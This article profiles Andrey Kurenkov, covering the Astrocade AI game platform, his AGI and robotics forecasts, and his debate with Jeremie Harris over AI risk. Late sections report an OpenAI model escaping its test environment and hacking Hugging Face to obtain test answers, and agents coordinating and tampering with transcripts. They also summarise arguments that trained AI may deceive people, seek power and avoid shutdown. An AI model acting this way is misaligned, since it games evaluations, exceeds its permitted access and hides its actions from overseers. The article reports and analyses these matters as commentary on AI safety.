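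The product he described two years later, on the Super Data Science Podcast, works differently. An agent, which is an LLM that can use tools and carry out a series of steps, writes the game's code and generates its images. Users can therefore make games that nobody is likely to have prepared parts for in advance. One user made a shooter in the style of the 1990s game Doom, in which Barbie-like dolls attack and the player fires a glitter gun.

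Kurenkov says the change became possible in 2025, when models got good enough for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets AI write it. The prepared parts then stopped helping and began to limit what people could make. He now tries to build things that won't be outdated when a better model arrives two or three months later, mostly by keeping them simple, which he says he learned to do "the hard way".

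The early scaffolding wasn't necessarily a mistake, since without it Astrocade would have had little to offer in 2023. In 2024 Kurenkov was already describing direct text-to-game as the long-term goal, so he expected the models to improve. The problem was that users' games depended on the prepared parts. AC-Teach avoided this problem because it used its teachers only during training. David Cahn of Sequoia, an investor in Astrocade, writes in *Investing in Astrocade* (under the name dcahn) that the team "rode the wave of underlying model capability improvement". This is a compliment, but it means that some of the progress came from other companies' models.

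Some scaffolding remains. Kurenkov says there is "no secret sauce" in the ingredients and that the hard part is combining the model, prompts and tools. All of these will need revising as models change.

### What counts as a good game?

To improve that combination, Astrocade has to measure whether a change makes the games better. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a request for a game has no single correct answer. Kurenkov's example of a real request is a cross between Tetris and a merging game, with a puzzle element, and he says there are a million possible ways to make it. An automatic test can check that a game runs, but not whether it's fun. He advises people making games to have others try them, because a game that seems fun to its maker may not be.

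Recommending games is hard for a related reason. If someone watches a short video to the end, they probably liked it. But many games have no end, and someone who plays for a minute could be enjoying the game or could be confused and about to give up. It's also hard to say which games are alike. Two puzzle games may share most of their rules, yet a small change in one can make a player love it or hate it. New games have no playing history. Letting players follow creators is a partial solution, since someone who liked one of a creator's games will probably like the next.

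### A feature or a product?

In 2024, Kurenkov said that "AI as a product often doesn't work", and that AI does better as a feature of something people already want. He was repeating a point others had made after Apple announced its AI features. His examples of failures were the Rabbit r1 and the Humane pin, two gadgets sold mainly on their AI. He made an exception for OpenAI because it sold access to a model without much else, but he noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic were adding features around their models.

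Krohn reminded him of this in 2026, paraphrasing "often doesn't" as the slightly stronger "rarely works", and suggested that Astrocade was about as pure an example of AI as a product as there is. Kurenkov replied that its product is games, since only a very small percentage of users make them and the rest come to play. He stood by his view "to an extent", and listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as exceptions that a startup has little hope of competing with. He gave Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, as a good example of adding something useful on top of other companies' models.

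He is right about why most people open Astrocade, and a player may not care how a game was made. But very few of those games would exist without AI, so AI is an unusually important feature. His exceptions for ChatGPT and Claude are a bigger problem. A rule about which AI products succeed isn't much use if it doesn't cover those two, and it becomes hard to disprove if every other success counts as a feature. The rule makes more sense as advice to startups, because a company that only resells access to a model can lose its customers as soon as the model's maker offers the same thing.

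Kurenkov mentioned that Anthropic had just launched a version of Claude for legal work, which may threaten even Harvey. He could only hope that Harvey had built enough of its own to keep its customers. He thinks Astrocade's best protection is its community of experienced creators, which is harder to copy than its software.

### How big is Astrocade?

In 2024 Kurenkov hoped for a wider test release of Astrocade by the end of the year. According to Fortune, it launched in August 2025, after years of work by a team of 13. Astrocade (2026) announced the following May that "more than 20 million engaged users" had joined in eight months. The company didn't define "engaged", and PocketGamer.biz's *Astrocade raises $56m to expand AI-powered games creation platform* (2026) reports the figure as a claim.

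Fortune reported about five million monthly active users, 140 million plays a month and more than 75,000 games. Five million is the better measure of Astrocade's size, since the larger figure seems to count everyone who has ever joined. So Krohn's "tens of millions of active users" in the June interview looks too high. Fortune's numbers match those that dcahn published, so they probably come from the company too. dcahn adds that monthly plays were six million five months earlier.

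Astrocade announced $56 million in new funding from two rounds, the latest led by Sequoia and the earlier one by Sea, an Asian games and internet company. Krohn gave the total as $68 million, so the other $12 million presumably came from previous investors. Kurenkov confirmed in the interview that the company had set aside $10 million for creators and was already paying them for each play of a popular game.

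In June 2026, people could make and play games on Astrocade for free. Kurenkov joked that the investors pay for things "and then we'll figure out how to make money later". The growth shows that many people like free games, but it doesn't yet show that Astrocade can earn enough to pay for the AI that makes them.

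## What does he expect from AI, and which dangers worry him?

Kurenkov expects AI to speed up science and greatly change everyday life, but he doubts it will either solve everything or kill everyone. In 2024 he could easily imagine human-level AI within two or three years. In 2026 he gave no new date and complained about how people use the term AGI. He thinks scams and unhealthy attachment to chatbots get too little attention compared with extinction. Jeremie Harris, his co-host on Last Week in AI, worries much more about extinction.

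### Two or three years

Kurenkov changed his mind about when AGI might arrive a couple of months before he spoke to the Super Data Science Podcast in the summer of 2024. Until then, he had thought it might come soon or might take decades, because he wasn't sure that scaling models up would be enough and because models could take in very little text at once.

The second problem had shrunk quickly. As he remembered it, ChatGPT started with a limit of 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and by mid-2024 some models accepted 250,000 or a million. Krohn estimated that a million tokens was about ten novels. Newer models such as Claude 3.5 were also outperforming larger and more complex ones.

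Kurenkov thought human-level AI would need two things that models still lacked. It would have to work independently for a while, as an agent, whereas models passively gave one output for each input. It would also need vision, audio and "ideally" movement. He expected researchers to manage this because so many talented people were working on different parts of the problem, with giant companies paying for it.

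Kurenkov guessed that GPT-4 had cost perhaps $10 million to train and that its successor might cost $100 million or $1 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the increase in training cost from GPT-4 to its successor was probably smaller than Kurenkov thought.

Kurenkov knew that money and talent don't guarantee a result. He pointed out that air travel and computer chips had improved exponentially before flattening out. GPT-4 was more than a year old, nothing clearly better had appeared, and there was no GPT-5. He said "we just don't" know whether AI progress would flatten too, but he had come to think it unlikely. He was right about agents, at least, and by June 2026 he was describing AI that no longer needed constant "babysitting" to write code.

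Kurenkov changed his mind about a year after GPT-4 came out, and in the conversation he named no single model as the cause. Krohn credits GPT-4 in his summary of the episode, but in the conversation he called it a turning point for himself.

He compared living with his new belief to knowing that a meteor is coming. To stay sane, he said, it helps to remember that some things will get better and some will get worse.

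### What would count as AGI?

Two years later, he told the Super Data Science Podcast that he hates the way people discuss AGI, because they almost never have a definition in mind. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was giving a talk about AGI at Stanford, Kurenkov had asked him what the term meant. Karpathy answered, "I know it when I see it", a line from a US Supreme Court justice's opinion on pornography.

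Kurenkov then suggested that AGI is real once AI has fundamentally transformed society. A minute later he argued instead that AGI is the opposite of specialized AI. GPT-3 was general because it could do many things with text, unlike AlphaGo, which plays only Go. By that standard AGI arrived in 2020 at the latest, and the remaining differences are in how general and capable a system is.

He also said his favorite definition of AGI comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI* by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023). They rate a system on how many kinds of task it can do and how well. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most of them. The higher levels require a system to beat 90%, 99% and 100% of skilled adults.

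Whether his 2024 forecast was accurate depends on the definition used. "Two or three years" from July 2024 means between July 2026 and July 2027.

| What AGI means | How the 2024 forecast looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that can do many different things | True before he made it |
| AI that matches skilled people at most non-physical work | Arguable now, with seven months left |
| The same, plus physical work | Likely to fail, by his own later forecast for robots |
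| AI that has fundamentally transformed society | No agreed way to tell |

The second row is the fairest reading, since in 2024 he used "AGI" and "human-level" AI interchangeably and treated movement as desirable rather than essential. Even on that reading, the forecast is hard to mark wrong, because he said he could "easily see it happening" and didn't attach a probability to it. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance could have said the same.

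His 2026 complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own forecast. He compared AGI to an approaching meteor four years after GPT-3 came out, so he clearly meant more by "AGI" than generality.

### A robot that does the dishes

In June 2026, Kurenkov thought the technology for a household robot that does laundry and dishes could exist within two to three years. He said that two years earlier he would probably have guessed a decade.

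He gave the ten-year figure in hindsight. In the 2024 interview he was already saying that robotics might not take as long as people had thought, because investors had started investing heavily in it the year before. If he privately expected a household robot to take ten years and AGI two or three, he must have been thinking of AGI mainly as software.

He had always considered household robots a hard problem because they need perception, motor control and common sense all at once. Progress on humanoid robots since 2024 surprised him, particularly at the companies 1X and Figure. He still takes their demos "with a grain of salt", and he noted that robots filmed doing kung fu or parkour can't do basic chores.

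Kurenkov now thinks the main obstacle will be economic. He wouldn't pay $50,000, or about $27 a day over five years, for a robot to wash his dishes. But 1X began taking orders for its Neo robot at $20,000 in October 2025, or about $11 a day over the same period, so price may matter less than he suggests.

In 2024 he had also worried about the safety of household robots, since a heavy metal machine with a software bug is dangerous around children and pets. Krohn reminded him of this in 2026, but Kurenkov talked about capability and cost instead. Better AI models don't remove that danger, which could easily delay household robots even after they can do the chores.

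### Why he doubts superintelligence

Kurenkov calls himself a skeptic about ASI. He told Krohn that physics, computation and science all have inherent limits. In science, he said, "you can't just come up and know the answer to something", because someone has to run experiments in the physical world. He is enthusiastic about AI accelerating science and hopes it will help cure diseases, but he doesn't think it will "magically solve everything" once it is good enough.

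This argument is mostly about what ASI could do, and it leaves open whether ASI is possible. A machine could be far better than the best people in nearly every field and still be far below the limits of physics. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and there is no reason to think evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence.

The need for experiments is a better argument because experiments limit how fast research can go. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace if the experiments took as long as before. But a clever researcher also needs fewer experiments. If choosing them better halved the time they took, the project would run four times as fast.

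Recent work in biology fits his argument fairly well. According to the show notes for Last Week in AI's *Fable 5.1, Astra Tease, Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Anthropic reported large gains from its newest models in designing proteins that bind to a target, and the example in the notes had been checked in a laboratory. Other researchers used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, but had to make and test the viruses to learn that some could kill drug-resistant E. coli. Some fields, however, need no laboratory. In July 2026 the podcast covered Anthropic's report that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptography, where the work is mathematics and code. The same episode covered a claim by the company Weko.ai to have early evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Kurenkov's limit probably matters less in AI research than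 in medicine, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow.

### Do the same limits make AI safer?

Kurenkov says he isn't "as worried about the extremes", partly because of his doubts about ASI. Those doubts are a reason to think one kind of disaster is less likely, in which a machine thinks for a few days, invents technology nobody has imagined, and takes over. If inventions need testing, the machine would need laboratories, materials and time, and people might notice.

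Much of the harm AI could do requires no new science, because nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and badly secured computers already exist. Causing damage can also be easier than preventing it. A drug has to work in most patients without poisoning them, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, so an AI that could never cure cancer might still help someone start an epidemic.

An AI also doesn't have to be superintelligent to escape control. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. The September show notes from Last Week in AI describe thousands of AI agents coordinating through tens of thousands of messages and tampering with transcripts. Nobody died, and this was far from extinction, but no limit from physics or experimental science prevented it.

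So his skepticism about ASI gives him a reason to expect slower and less total disasters. It has little bearing on misuse, or on large numbers of merely competent agents doing things their developers didn't intend. He mentioned misuse in 2024, when he praised people working to stop AI from helping anyone build nuclear weapons.

### Scams before extinction

In 2026, Kurenkov said "we should be worried" about AI. He complains that people prefer exciting stories, such as the Terminator or self-replicating machines, and overlook duller harms that are already happening.

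His main example is AI-powered scamming, which he told the Super Data Science Podcast is probably among the most harmful uses of AI today. He doubted that many people would have named it as the top risk two years earlier. He gave no figures. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, had already warned about automated, personally targeted phishing in 2018.

His other example is people who become obsessed with chatbots, treat them as romantic partners, and lose the ability to socialize. China has since acted on a similar worry. In the summer of 2026, it banned customizable AI companions over concerns about addiction and birth rates.

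He thinks utopians make the same mistake as doomsayers when they imagine everyone writing poetry while machines do the work. He expects something in the middle, though he admitted that this "might be a cop out answer". The middle is a sensible guess for most new technologies, but the answer is a bit of a cop-out because it leaves out how likely the extremes are. Even a small chance of an extreme can matter more than everything in between.

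Kurenkov is also comparing a present harm, scams, with a possible future one, extinction. He may be right that scams do more damage today, but that wouldn't show that they deserve more effort than preventing a catastrophe. The two harms may also be connected. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue that today's AI could raise existential risk indirectly, for example by damaging the information people need to deal with other threats.

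### The argument with Harris

That paper was on the reading list for *AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a special episode of Last Week in AI in which Kurenkov and Harris debated the subject for more than two hours instead of covering the news. They spent about 25 minutes on definitions before discussing any scenarios. Later segments covered existential risk within five years and whether anyone could control an AGI.

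They also discussed two ways training can go wrong. The first is a failure of outer alignment, which means giving a system the right goal. A chatbot rewarded for answers that people rate highly may flatter them instead of being honest. The second is a failure of inner alignment, which means that the system learns the goal it was given. A model may learn a different goal that produces the same behavior during training, so nobody notices until it meets a new situation.

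*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, also on the list, argues that these problems could become seriously dangerous. An AGI trained by today's methods could learn to deceive people because deception earns more reward. It could also acquire goals that conflict with human interests and pursue them in situations its developers never tested. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so the system would have a reason to seek them and to avoid being shut down. Kurenkov's points about physics don't really answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on magic or unlimited intelligence.

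Harris has made his own concerns public through his company, Gladstone AI. The US State Department commissioned a study from Gladstone in November 2022, and Harris co-wrote the resulting report, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* (2024). It warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction if people use it as a weapon or lose control of it. Among other measures, it proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train models.

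Krohn, who knows both men, says that Harris is also generally optimistic about AI. According to Krohn, Harris thinks that even a 1% chance of losing all or much of humanity would justify putting resources into prevention. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

Kurenkov also mentioned a much higher number in the 2024 interview, saying that some reasonable people, including Harris, see something like a one-in-five chance that AI will kill half of humanity within three years. He was paraphrasing off the cuff, so it shouldn't count as Harris's own estimate. Half of humanity dying would be the worst disaster in history, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might recover.

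Kurenkov could object that any such percentage is close to a guess, and that multiplying a made-up probability by a huge number can justify almost anything. He does say that nobody can predict the future, but if that's true, nobody can be confident that the risk is tiny either.

In practice, they disagree less than this suggests. In June 2024, a listener gave the podcast a three-star review and asked for less AI doom. In Last Week in AI's *new Sora rival, OpenAI robotics, understanding GPT4, AGI by 2027?* (2024), Kurenkov replied that alignment and safety are "things that everyone should care about", including people who don't worry about extinction. Soon afterward, he told Krohn that the world needs people working to prevent catastrophe, even if he doesn't share their level of concern.

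Krohn raised a problem with judging who is right. If the world spends heavily to prevent a disaster and the disaster never comes, the worriers can say the spending worked. Kurenkov answered with the Cold War, when people feared nuclear destruction and avoided it. The example is encouraging, but it probably supports Harris more than Kurenkov, because governments took that danger very seriously.

### After the summer of 2026

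In the February 2026 Last Week in AI episode *Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-codex, Seedance 2.0, GLM-5*, Kurenkov described misalignment in which a model "starts doing silly things". He said the cause was less an intention to misbehave than "an inability to do what it is supposed to". He was discussing research by Anthropic and may only have been summarizing it. In the Hugging Face hack, which became public a few weeks after his June interview, agents coordinated an attack and tampered with the records, so incompetence does not explain their behavior.

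He and Harris were still making their podcast, Last Week in AI, in September, and the incidents took up a lot of it. They normally cover policy and safety late in the episode, but on 11 August they put it first and gave it about 74 of the 118 minutes, including almost half an hour on the OpenAI agents. They also covered a proposed "AI Kill Switch" law, a letter in which OpenAI and Anthropic staff asked the US government to help pace AI progress, and *AI 2040*, a proposal for the US and China to slow AI down until alignment improves.

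The show notes list the stories but not what each host thought of them. They show that Kurenkov was giving far more airtime to AI escaping control than to scams. Any news podcast might have done the same that month, because several companies' models had broken into other people's computers.
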